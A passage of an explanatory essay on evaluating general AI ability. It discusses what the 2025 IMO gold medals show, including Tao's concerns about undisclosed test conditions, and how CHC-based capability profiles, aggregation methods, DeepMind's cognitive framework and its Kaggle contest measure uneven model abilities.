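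Its follow-up, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), reviewed the exam problem by problem. In the ratings below, Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, judges how hard each problem is for people. A rating of 5 means an easy IMO problem, and 50 means a "brutal" one.

| Problem | Rating | Subject | For a person | The OpenAI and DeepMind models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | combinatorics and geometry | one insight settles it | solved, with a lot of algebra in place of the insight |
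| 2 | 20 | geometry | a long grind | solved by grinding |
| 3 | 25 | number theory | surprisingly direct | solved by the usual human route |
| 4 | 15 | number theory | direct, with many cases | solved by the usual human route |
| 5 | 15 | algebra | direct | solved by the usual human route |
| 6 | 50 | combinatorics | needs creativity, abstraction and a long proof | did not find the right answer |

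In Problem 1, which is about "sunny" lines, the points that the lines must cover form a triangle. When there are four or more lines, one of them must run along a side of that triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle and one line fewer, so only the case of three lines needs working out. Chen's solution makes this reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributed to a lack of spatial intuition.

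In problem 3, a function obeys a divisibility rule for every pair of positive whole numbers, and contestants must find how large its values can get. They can therefore test the rule with any numbers they like, and the obvious choice, prime numbers, leads to a solution. Problem 6 has no such obvious approach. A naive guess gives 4,048, but a much better answer exists, and proving that it is the best possible is harder than finding it.

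AI systems had already solved problems at least as hard as the five they solved here. In May 2025 Google reported that Deep Think had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in one of its attempts. The exam was also unusually lopsided. Only one other exam since 2000 had five of its six problems rated 25 or lower, and only two problems besides the sixth had reached 50 in that period. The result therefore placed the models' ability somewhere between 25 and 50, where Epoch AI already thought it lay.

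In its view, the improvement was in reliability. The models could submit one solution per problem, and none of the five proofs had logical gaps.

The comparison has a weakness because Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, and Epoch AI itself had warned that different things are hard for machines. Problem 1 has the lowest rating on the paper, yet none of the public models that MathArena tested solved it. It may have been one of the harder problems for a language model in July 2025, and solving it may have been a larger advance than the rating suggests. Epoch AI's reading of the proofs partly answers this objection, since it found only laborious algebra in them. Claude Fable 5 has since solved all six of the 2026 problems, so the upper end of the range has also moved.

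### Six problems a year

Even a well-balanced paper has only six problems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one system has a 70 percent chance of solving any given problem and another has a 90 percent chance. If a gold medal takes five full solutions, the weaker system wins it in 42 percent of contests and the stronger in 89 percent. A single gold medal therefore only roughly doubles the odds that the system that won it is the stronger one.

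A medal also reduces a score to a yes or no. DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. In the forum thread *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), Ralph Furman considered that performance "morally" gold, reasoning that any student who solved four problems would pick up a point on the other two. Joseph Myers, who had helped mark the proofs, replied that partial marks on the hardest problems are difficult to get and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing.

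Comparing results from different years does not solve the problem. *IMO 2025*, written by someone who helped set and mark the exam, says its content varies so much that it is essentially impossible to compare today's models exactly with last year's. In *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, OpenAI's Alexander Wei also pointed to luck. He said that some possible papers would have suited the model much better than the students and others much worse, and that the 2025 paper fell somewhere in the middle.

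### Undisclosed conditions

IMO president Gregor Dolinar declined to validate the companies' methods and said the organisation could not tell whether the results were reproducible, according to the full statement in Jiang's thread. He vouched only that a correct proof is valid whoever or whatever produced it, which leaves open what it took to produce these proofs.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a former IMO gold medallist, explained why that gap matters. An AI's capability, he wrote, can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help it receives and with how its makers report the results, though people are tempted to treat it as "a singular quantity" that puts a task either within reach or out of reach. He asked readers to imagine a team of students whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give them days per problem,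 or put them in a machine that makes months pass for them during the exam. The leader might rewrite the questions, allow textbooks and software, let all six students work together, steer them away from dead ends, or hand in only the best of their six answers. If all the answers were poor, the leader could quietly withdraw the team. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could win gold under some of these.

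The companies say their 2025 systems worked without rewritten questions, software or extra days. Other changes did apply, or outsiders cannot rule them out. DeepMind gave its model hints, and each system worked in parallel, which resembles the six students working together. Noam Brown declined to go into detail when the interviewer asked OpenAI's team about its parallel system. NVIDIA's 2026 entry closely resembled Tao's time machine, because it used months of processor time in less than two hours. Riehl compared the common practice of generating many solutions and submitting the best to students working separately and then pooling their answers, and thought human scores would probably rise under the same arrangement.

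Small amounts of help can matter a great deal. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that including even the number 6 in the model's instructions for problem 4 of 2025 would have been cheating. According to Marcus and Ernest Davis in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Huang and Yang included problem-specific hints in two cases when they got a public Gemini model to the gold level.

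The silent withdrawal Tao described distorts the evidence even if every published result is honest. Suppose ten companies enter systems that each have a 20 percent chance of gold, and only the winners announce their results. The public then has an 89 percent chance of hearing about at least one gold medal. Before the contest, Kevin Buzzard worried that nobody knew who would enter and then keep quiet about a poor result. He and Myers also set out two conditions for a fair test. The coordinators who mark the students' scripts should also mark the AI's, and the AI should choose which of its attempts to submit without human help. NVIDIA's entry met both conditions a year later.

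The post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's points but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another, since almost any high-school student given all the advantages he lists, except internet searches, proof-checking software and outright hints, would still score zero. Epoch AI was similarly unconcerned that AlphaProof had needed days in 2024, because engineers can usually make a system faster once it can do a task at all. A year later, the leading models did finish in time. These replies establish that the mathematical ability was real. Tao's warning still applies to claims that a machine equals a medallist, and to estimates of the chance that a narrower system could have won.

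### Short problems with known solutions

An IMO contestant knows before starting that each problem has a solution, that the solution is short enough to write out in the exam, and that school mathematics is enough to find it. Researchers know none of this about an open question. Wei estimated that a substantial piece of research takes about 1,500 hours, compared with the average of 1.5 hours a contestant has for each problem, and called the gap "very intimidating". Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in Willison (2025), suspected that the obstacles to AI doing research were largely those that keep it from doing many other jobs, including long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards. Research also requires someone to choose the question. Brown agreed that models were much better at solving problems than at thinking of good ones, and pointed out that even writing an IMO problem takes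 mathematicians a lot of work.

Doubts that AI can do research mathematics have become harder to defend. Marcus and Davis called it "pure fantasy" that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, but Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of 67 research problems. That progress does not make the IMO a better test, because researchers discovered AI's ability to contribute to open problems by trying it on such problems.

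### What a medal predicts in a person

Buzzard has an IMO gold medal, but he remembered arriving at Cambridge "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there", so even in his case contest skill was not the same as research skill. Andy Jiang partly disagreed. He imagined a gold medallist, available at all hours, who could settle the small, self-contained questions that come up in research. Such an assistant would be useful for its contest skill, but its usefulness would not be evidence of other abilities.

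Buzzard did become a research mathematician, after years of further study. A medal helps predict a person's later success largely because people can go on learning. The contest does not test this ability, and examiners can assume that a teenager has it, but not that a model does if it retains nothing after a session ends. Even for people, the prediction is imperfect. Marcus and Davis note that many excellent mathematicians never excelled at contests and that many medallists had ordinary careers.

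Human contestants can be assumed to have other abilities that a machine may lack. When the interviewer asked whether the International Physics Olympiad would be harder for the model, Wei said it would, because that contest includes an experiment. His colleague Sheryl Hsu added that they would need to solve robotics first. A human mathematics medallist can pick up laboratory apparatus, even if they handle it clumsily. The poem *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad* argues more broadly that people draw on a lifetime's experience of the physical world when they do mathematics, while the symbols an AI uses have no comparable grounding.

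### Whether the winner was a general model

OpenAI's account of its 2025 system is a reason to give the medal more weight. Brown and Wei had earlier worked on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and Brown on poker. Those projects took years, and each produced a system that could do only one thing. This time a core team of three did the final work in a couple of months, using methods for longer thinking, parallel work and hard-to-check tasks that OpenAI had used or planned to use in other systems. Hsu said that nothing in the model was "very bespoke to IMO". If so, years of work on a single task cannot explain the model's score as they explain Deep Blue's win.

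A general method can produce a specialised model. In the forum thread *OpenAI IMO Gold Medal* (Asher, 2025), Jiang gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, which was trained with a general method but could only play Go. Brown said that OpenAI had collected and trained on high-quality mathematical data, so the model had prepared for mathematics, if not for the IMO specifically. Marcus and Davis saw little reason to assume that undisclosed techniques would work on other kinds of problem. They thought the odd style of the proofs suggested something other than a standard language model, but Wei said the team had simply not spent time making the output readable.

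Even if OpenAI's claim is accurate, it rules out only one rival explanation, that the system is narrow. The invented example divided systems into general and narrow, but a language model can also be broad and uneven, able to discuss almost anything but excellent at only a few things. Such a model might win gold quite often, and OpenAI's description fits it as well as it fits a system with human-level ability in every area.

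Another objection is that success on IMO proofs may not carry over to tasks that are hard to check. Reinforcement learning requires scoring the model's attempts, which a program can do instantly when the answer is a number. Brown stressed that IMO proofs run to several pages and take experts hours to grade, and presented success on them as a sign that the new methods could handle hard-to-check tasks. A sceptic in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* replied that proofs are in principle among the easiest things to check, because anyone can translate them into a formal language and let software verify each step. On this view, the model may simply have acquired an internal proof-checker, which would not help it act in messy real-world conditions.

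Epoch AI's position lies between the two. Software could not directly check proofs in ordinary language, but mathematicians have well-developed standards for judging them, and a model that can meet such standards might also do well in other fields where experts know good work when they see it. The following year, the NVIDIA team's system gave its own proofs too many marks on the two hardest problems, which supports the view that checking is difficult. Still, mathematicians who examine a proof nearly always end up agreeing, whereas experts can disagree for years about a business strategy or an economic policy. Success at the IMO is therefore weak evidence about work of that kind. OpenAI's perfect score at the university programming final two months later extended the result to a second subject, but one in which hidden tests do the marking. According to OpenAI's (2026) summary of a conversation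 in March 2026, Tao and the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, still thought that AI helps mathematicians most when verification is strong.

### The goalposts dispute

When machines pass a test that people once regarded as a sign of intelligence, critics often decide that it was a poor test, which enthusiasts call moving the goalposts. Arithmetic offers a fair way to judge this complaint. An observer's estimate before a contest must equal the average of the possible estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In the first row of the table, 140 systems in 1,000 win, raising the estimate for them to 68 percent, and 860 fail, lowering it to 0.6 percent. The weighted average is the original 10 percent. Anyone who would count a failure against a system must therefore be willing to count a success in its favour, though perhaps by less.

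In an exchange from July 2025, one critic broke this rule. Public models had just done badly on the IMO problems, and someone posting as Jxmo told the critic, Ravid Shwartz, that "if they did well, you'd be complaining that they overfit", meaning that the models had been fitted to the test and had learned little else. Shwartz agreed, "because they are". Someone who counts a low score against the models but would dismiss a high one is not using the test as evidence. Another participant, Rohit, was more consistent. He expected AI to solve any problem that developers concentrated on for long enough, and asked only whether the solution would carry over to other fields. Someone with this view can discount a gold medal as long as they also discount a failure.

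Revising a test is sound when independent evidence shows that a system can pass it without the trait it is meant to measure. AlphaProof provided that evidence for the IMO because it could write only formal proofs and so was clearly narrow. A critic who moved from 5 percent to 60 percent on those grounds had learned something. But it is circular to argue that the contest can be passed without general ability because the winner is only a machine and therefore lacks it. Under that reasoning, no result could ever count as evidence of general ability, and a critic who will not name a result that would count may be suspected of reasoning this way.

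Some people accused Tao of moving the goalposts. A commenter in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* thought he had gone from appreciating AI to a kind of denial, and another conceded that his facts were right but felt he was missing the bigger picture. His defenders answered that he was asking for pre-registration, in which researchers publish their method before running a test. They have the better case, because Tao declined to comment on *any* self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand, and every company could meet that condition. Developers also set new targets after each success. "There's always a next hurdle," said Brown. For him, the first was reasoning, then came tasks that are hard to check, and the next is inventing new questions.

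Epoch AI's forecast is a harder case because Epoch AI said in advance which results would surprise it. A language model then solved problem 3, one of the outcomes to which Epoch AI had given a 5 percent chance, yet Epoch AI concluded that little had changed. It had a good reason: Chen rated this problem's difficulty at only 25, and problems in that position are usually much harder. Readers could still see the explanation as an excuse made after the event, because the forecast had used a problem's position on the paper as a proxy for its difficulty. A forecast about problems rated 40 or above would have left much less room for dispute.

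## Batteries of cognitive tests and the capability profile

A system that wins a gold medal in mathematics may still do poorly at much else. To find out, testers can measure many abilities and report a *capability profile*, which gives a separate score for each ability instead of one overall score or a yes-or-no verdict. Two teams have designed capability profiles by drawing on the psychology of human intelligence. A team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety published its profile in October 2025, and Google DeepMind followed in March 2026.

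A profile is most useful for a *jagged* system, one very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, got full marks for calculus in the Hendrycks team's tests and none for judging simple patterns in music. People are uneven too, but someone who does well on one mental test usually does at least fairly well on the rest. Psychologists arrived at the idea of general intelligence by studying this tendency.

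### How psychologists mapped human abilities

Suppose a thousand people take thirty short tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and recall. Scores on nearly all the tests will correlate with one another, some more strongly than others. Vocabulary scores, for example, predict reading scores better than they predict how fast someone can cross out every letter *e* on a page. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce this pattern.

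The simplest version has a single factor:

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score on test $j$, $f_i$ is that person's level on the hidden factor, $\lambda_j$ (the "loading") is how strongly the test depends on the factor, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score, including luck. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. A vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a reading test with a loading of 0.7 should correlate at 0.56. Analysts estimate the loadings from the measured correlations and add factors until the predicted correlations fit the measured ones. The factors often correlate with one another, so a further analysis can find a more general factor behind them.

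The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of many such analyses. It has three levels. The general factor, *g*, is at the top. Broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed are below it, and narrow ones, such as working out a rule from examples, are at the bottom. A version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Fourati (2025) points out in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that nearly all the major IQ tests of the past three decades have followed the theory.

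AI researchers made little use of this work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that they rarely referred to a field that had already defined general intelligence when they argued over whether language models had it.

### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses "a well-educated adult" in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The team of 33 includes McGrew, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, the critic who proposed the test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. They compare a system with one educated person, not with the pooled knowledge of every expert. They also leave out economic value, arguing that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. They reserve the term "Replacement AI" for a system that does almost all tasks,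 including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

They took ten domains from the theory, leaving out physical abilities such as touch and movement, and gave each a weight of 10 percent. A system that passes everything scores 100 percent and counts as AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Induction, for example, is worth four of the ten points for reasoning.

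Each test describes a kind of task and gives examples. Many are adapted from tests for people, and anyone can give them to a system and grade the answers by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed set of questions because a system can do well on a fixed set without having the ability it is meant to measure. They advise testers to use the best tests available at the time, and to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them. The table gives sample tasks and the published scores, each out of 10. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and GPT-5 ran in its "Auto" mode.

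| Domain | Examples of what a tester asks for | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | the five main personality traits; what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | the missing letter in "do_r"; the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | a hidden sorting rule, worked out from feedback; a travel plan that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
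| Working memory | a list of nonsense words put in alphabetical order; questions about a film just watched | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | an address mentioned earlier in the day; the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | **0** |
| Long-term memory retrieval | many uses for a pencil; a correct response to a question about a campaign Napoleon never fought | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | the number of people in a picture; which shape is a rotated copy of another | 0 | 4 |
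| Auditory processing | a transcript of a talk; which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copying text for a minute; moving a pointer quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, which was measured with three kinds of test: linking new pieces of information, remembering the gist of a story or event, and repeating something exactly. All three require the system to remember new information after the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result "amnesia" because users have to supply the same background every time.

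Both models' retrieval score of 4 came entirely from producing ideas quickly, where they earned four of the six points. They earned none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In hearing, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or distinguishing the sounds within words. In vision, it got two of four points for perception and none for spatial reasoning.

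These scores are now old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published that November, used their scores for its "frontier model". Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model such as GPT-6 Astra, and the gaps may have narrowed or closed. In 2025 the team thought a score of 100 percent was unlikely within a year, but without new scores nobody can say how close the latest systems have come.

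It is also unclear what a real person would score. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100 percent represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not just anyone with a college degree. One sample question asks for the value of $k$ that makes the integral of $kxe^{-2x}$ from zero to infinity equal to 1. Many well-educated adults could not find the answer, which is 4. Without scores from a sample of people, the gap between GPT-5's 57 percent and 100 percent does not show how far GPT-5 is from an ordinary graduate, who would also lose marks.

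### Adding up an uneven profile

The total of 57 percent is the unweighted average of the ten scores, so full marks in mathematics offset a zero in memory. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but an average does not reflect that.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$-th root, penalizes uneven scores more than an arithmetic mean does. A system with 90 percent in one ability and 10 percent in another has an arithmetic mean of 50 but a geometric mean of 30, the square root of 900. A system with 50 percent in each ability gets 50 on both means.

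Fourati, a researcher at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, treats both as cases of one formula, the generalised mean:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The generalized mean raises each score $s_i$ to the power $p$, averages the results, and raises that average to the power $1/p$. When $p$ is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. When $p$ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more, giving 18 for the system with scores of 90 and 10. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score in the profile. Lowering $p$ therefore reduces how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses.

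Fourati did not settle on one exponent, because strict ones give real but uneven progress a score near zero and lenient ones hide failures. His coherence-based measure is the average of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which is proportional to the area under the curve of $M_p$ against $p$. The two models scored as follows.

| Way of combining the ten scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
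| Arithmetic mean ($p$ = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| Generalised mean with $p$ = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean ($p$ = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean ($p$ = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence-based measure | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from 58 percent for GPT-5 instead of the published 57, which raises its results by a point at most. His treatment of zeros matters far more. A single zero in a profile makes its geometric mean zero, so he replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. With this change, GPT-5 gets 16 percent instead of zero.

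No experiment determined the size of the floor, and the geometric mean depends heavily on it. With the published scores, GPT-5 gets about 31 percent with a floor of a thousandth, 15 percent with a millionth, and 8 percent with a billionth. The figure of 16 percent therefore reflects the choice of floor at least as much as the model's abilities.

The coherence-based measure is steadier because it also averages in the lenient exponents. The published scores give about 23 percent with Fourati's floor and 22 percent with a true zero. But if GPT-5 scored even 1 percent of full marks on long-term memory, the measure would rise to about 36 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe the memory score as near zero, so their marking is too coarse to distinguish these cases. Their scores support a figure in the twenties or thirties, not exactly 24.

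A small improvement in the worst domain has a similar effect. Fourati imagined a successor to GPT-5 that scores 3 out of 10 for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its arithmetic mean would rise only from 57 to 60, but its geometric mean would jump from about 15 to 54. That jump is reasonable if memory really is a bottleneck, since a system that starts to remember becomes useful for many new things, but it greatly exaggerates the progress if memory is only one ability among ten.

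On ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 percent. Fourati cites these results in support of his measure, since its score for GPT-5, 24 percent, is closer to them than 58 percent is. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one set of puzzles and an average over ten abilities are on different scales, and agreement between them could easily be a coincidence.

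He also applied geometric means within the domains, which reduced GPT-5's scores of 60 percent for hearing and 40 percent for vision almost to zero. He concluded that even 24 percent was an upper bound. Applied this way, the rule is so strict that a person who understands every word of a conversation but cannot hold a beat would also score close to zero for hearing, despite not being deaf.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They offer the total only "for convenience" and warn that it could mislead, citing a system that scores 90 percent overall but cannot store anything new. They recommend publishing the profile along with the total, though in practice people quote only the total. Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence, and wants reports to give both the average and a measure of balance.

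### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind, who divided cognition into ten faculties, thought that earlier efforts, including one by Hendrycks and colleagues, covered too little of human cognition and lacked solid comparisons with people. Their list of faculties draws on experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients as well as tests.

Eight of the faculties are building blocks. *Perception* takes in information, and *generation* produces text, speech or actions. *Attention* selects what to focus on. *Learning* acquires knowledge and skills, *memory* keeps them over time, and *reasoning* draws valid conclusions from them. *Metacognition* is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, such as judging how likely its answer is to be right. *Executive functions* include planning, holding back an unsuitable response and switching between approaches.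 The remaining two faculties, *problem solving* and *social cognition*, combine several of the others.

DeepMind divides the mind differently from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll domains. It counts attention and metacognition as faculties, but neither has its own domain in the Hendrycks list. Speed is worth a tenth of the marks in that list, but DeepMind does not count it as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind recommends measuring speed on every task instead. Its account of memory also includes two abilities that a test of recall would miss: remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information.

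The framework has three stages of testing. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should isolate that faculty, vary in format and difficulty, and stay private, and an independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. Second, a large, representative sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions. Third, testers calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. These ten percentages are the profile. Each should come with an estimate of its uncertainty, because a model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts.

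Percentiles compare a system's scores with those of real people, but they leave open which percentile counts as human-level. Burnell and colleagues say a system above the median in all ten faculties would likely do well in many real settings. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet that standard. Human abilities correlate, so the true share is larger, but most people would still fall below the median in at least one faculty. A system in the 99th percentile in all ten would have a profile that hardly any person has.

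DeepMind has published a method for measuring capability profiles but no scores for a real model. Burnell and colleagues show profiles for three hypothetical systems: one with clear weaknesses, one above the human median throughout, and one above everyone in the sample. They judge existing benchmarks inadequate for producing real profiles because many are public and few test learning, attention, metacognition or social cognition.

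### What the Kaggle contest produced

To fill the gaps, DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues invited entrants to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition. The $200,000 prize fund consisted of two $10,000 awards for each faculty and four $25,000 grand prizes.

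One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of short games that its co-designer describes in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. In the battle games, the player must learn which creatures beat which, then notice when the pattern reverses.

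Many of the failures were ones people would recognise. A version of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", concluded that it had to finish what it had started, and kept building. The model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn, then spent about ten turns rechecking inferior ones, by which point the rules were about to change. The human testers found the games trivial, but there were only five testers, far short of the large representative sample in DeepMind's protocol.

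Another entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), tested planning by asking models to draw up staff rotas. A conventional program can calculate the best possible rota, so each answer is scored from 0 to 100 instead of pass or fail. The models averaged 81.5 on small rotas, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led overall, but fell from 100 on small rotas to 53.8 on large ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 85 to 54 on medium rotas but lost by 31 to 48 on large ones. A single score therefore can't rank these models even on planning, which is only part of one faculty.

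*AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that people in the Kaggle community described a grand-prize entry as "blatant AI slop". This is weak evidence about the entry and even weaker evidence about the contest. Either way, prize judging does not replace the independent audit that DeepMind's own protocol requires.

The contest covered five of the ten faculties, so its entries could not make up a full profile even if all were sound. DeepMind's next benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam, instead tests whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

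### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people, so the resulting list can omit abilities that a machine lacks. An ability that every healthy adult has about equally produces no correlations and therefore no factor, however essential it is. Remembering that one had a conversation yesterday may be such an ability. Examiners seldom need to test whether an adult can do this, but a language model may be unable to.

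Correlations among human abilities also allow a short IQ test to give some indication of abilities it does not measure. Such predictions can fail badly for a machine, as with GPT-5, which got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage. Capabilities do correlate across AI systems, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which many capabilities rose together with the amount of computation used in training. But that may only mean that bigger models are better at most things, not that their abilities fall into the same categories as human abilities.

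Neither team claims that they do. Hendrycks and colleagues start from people because people are the only known example of general intelligence. They use the theory as a checklist of abilities to test and do not perform a factor analysis of AI systems. This is a reasonable reply, since a checklist only needs to cover what people can do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the approach highly for drawing on a century of test construction and for saying exactly whom the system must match. But if the theory is only a checklist, the human data do not justify the boundaries between the domains or the weight given to each.

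Burnell and colleagues call their taxonomy a starting point. They expect that some human faculties will prove irrelevant to machines and that machines will have abilities people lack. Language models, for example, receive text directly, without seeing or hearing it. The DeepMind team judges only what a system achieves, not how it does so, so a machine can pass using a process quite different from a human's.

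It is unclear whether models that pass these tests will also do well in practice. Decades of research link people's test scores to their success at work, but the co-designer of Turn Bench points out that little comparable evidence exists for language models, and that Turn Bench has not been shown to predict performance in real use. Burnell and colleagues agree that the links between faculties and practical tasks still need study, and that no cognitive test replaces a trial on the work a system will do. The Turn Bench account adds that a low score may reflect a poorly chosen prompt instead of a missing ability, and suggests testing each model with many prompts and reporting the range.

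Creativity shows how hard it is to complete a list of cognitive faculties. DeepMind did not list it as a separate faculty because judges disagree about what counts as good creative work. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tests it with tasks such as finding unusual uses for objects and writing short stories. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had the best overall scores, but no model led in every area, so if creativity is a single ability, performance is uneven within it, as it is across other abilities.

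### Weights and boundaries

Hendrycks and colleagues say they weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, but that other weights could be reasonable and the results depend on the choice. Doubling the weight of the two long-term memory domains lowers GPT-5's score from 57 to 51 percent, while doubling the weight of knowledge, language and mathematics raises it to 66 percent.

A different view of the mind can change the weights much more. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight, on the view that human thought depends on having a body. A system that scored zero on those abilities could reach at most 50 percent overall.

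An overall score depends on how abilities are divided into domains as well as how the domains are weighted. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities treats storing information in long-term memory and retrieving it as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two, with good reason, since learning a fact and recalling it later can fail separately. But if they had kept a single memory domain and averaged the two scores, GPT-5 would have 2 out of 10 there and no zero anywhere. With no change to the model, its arithmetic mean over nine domains would be 61 percent, only slightly higher than before, while its geometric mean would be about 54 percent instead of 15. Measures that penalize weak domains most heavily are therefore the most sensitive to how the domains are divided.

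GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no weighting can put the older model ahead. GPT-5 also falls short of full marks in eight of the ten, so it fails the team's definition unless only reading, writing and mathematics count. The profile is much stronger evidence that GPT-5 was not AGI by this standard than it is for any estimate of how far short it fell.

### Tools that stand in for a missing ability

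A language model with no long-term memory can reread a long record of earlier work at the start of each session, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because the model uses a strength to cover a weakness, which creates a brittle appearance of generality. They argue that rereading everything is slow, takes a lot of computation, and fails when a task accumulates days or weeks of material. Looking facts up in a database does not give the model experience of its own. They would prefer a component that keeps adjusting the model's internal settings as it learns.

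Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind take nearly the opposite position. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. The two approaches could give one product very different memory scores. A chatbot that automatically saves notes could tell its user the next day what was on the shopping list. Burnell and colleagues would credit the system with remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues would suspect a contortion, even though the chatbot would have correctly answered one of their own sample questions.

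The complaints about cost and long tasks are predictions, so testers can check them by running a system with saved notes for several weeks. If the system copes, where the notes are kept makes little practical difference. A stronger reason to distinguish notes from memory is that people also learn through practice. A new employee can write down every step of a procedure on the first day, but becomes fast and accurate only by practicing it. DeepMind's framework counts this kind of learning as part of a separate faculty, so a system with good notes could pass the framework's memory tests and still fail its learning tests.

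It is also unclear how much help the tester may give. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. One of their memory tasks requires a system to apply a user's preferences unprompted over time, but most of the sample questions specify exactly what to recall. A system could answer all of those and still need a person to notice when something it had learned was relevant.

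## Tests on unfamiliar tasks and on elementary ones

A model may solve a calculus problem because it can reason about calculus or because its training data held thousands of similar problems, and its score would be the same either way. François Chollet's ARC-AGI series is meant to distinguish the two by using tasks that the system should never have practised. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam instead uses questions so easy that only mistakes are informative.

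### Skill and what it costs to acquire

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did, or train the system on so many examples that little in the test is new. High skill then reflects the developers' effort more than the system's intelligence. To judge intelligence, a tester also has to know how much built-in knowledge and training the system needed to reach that skill.

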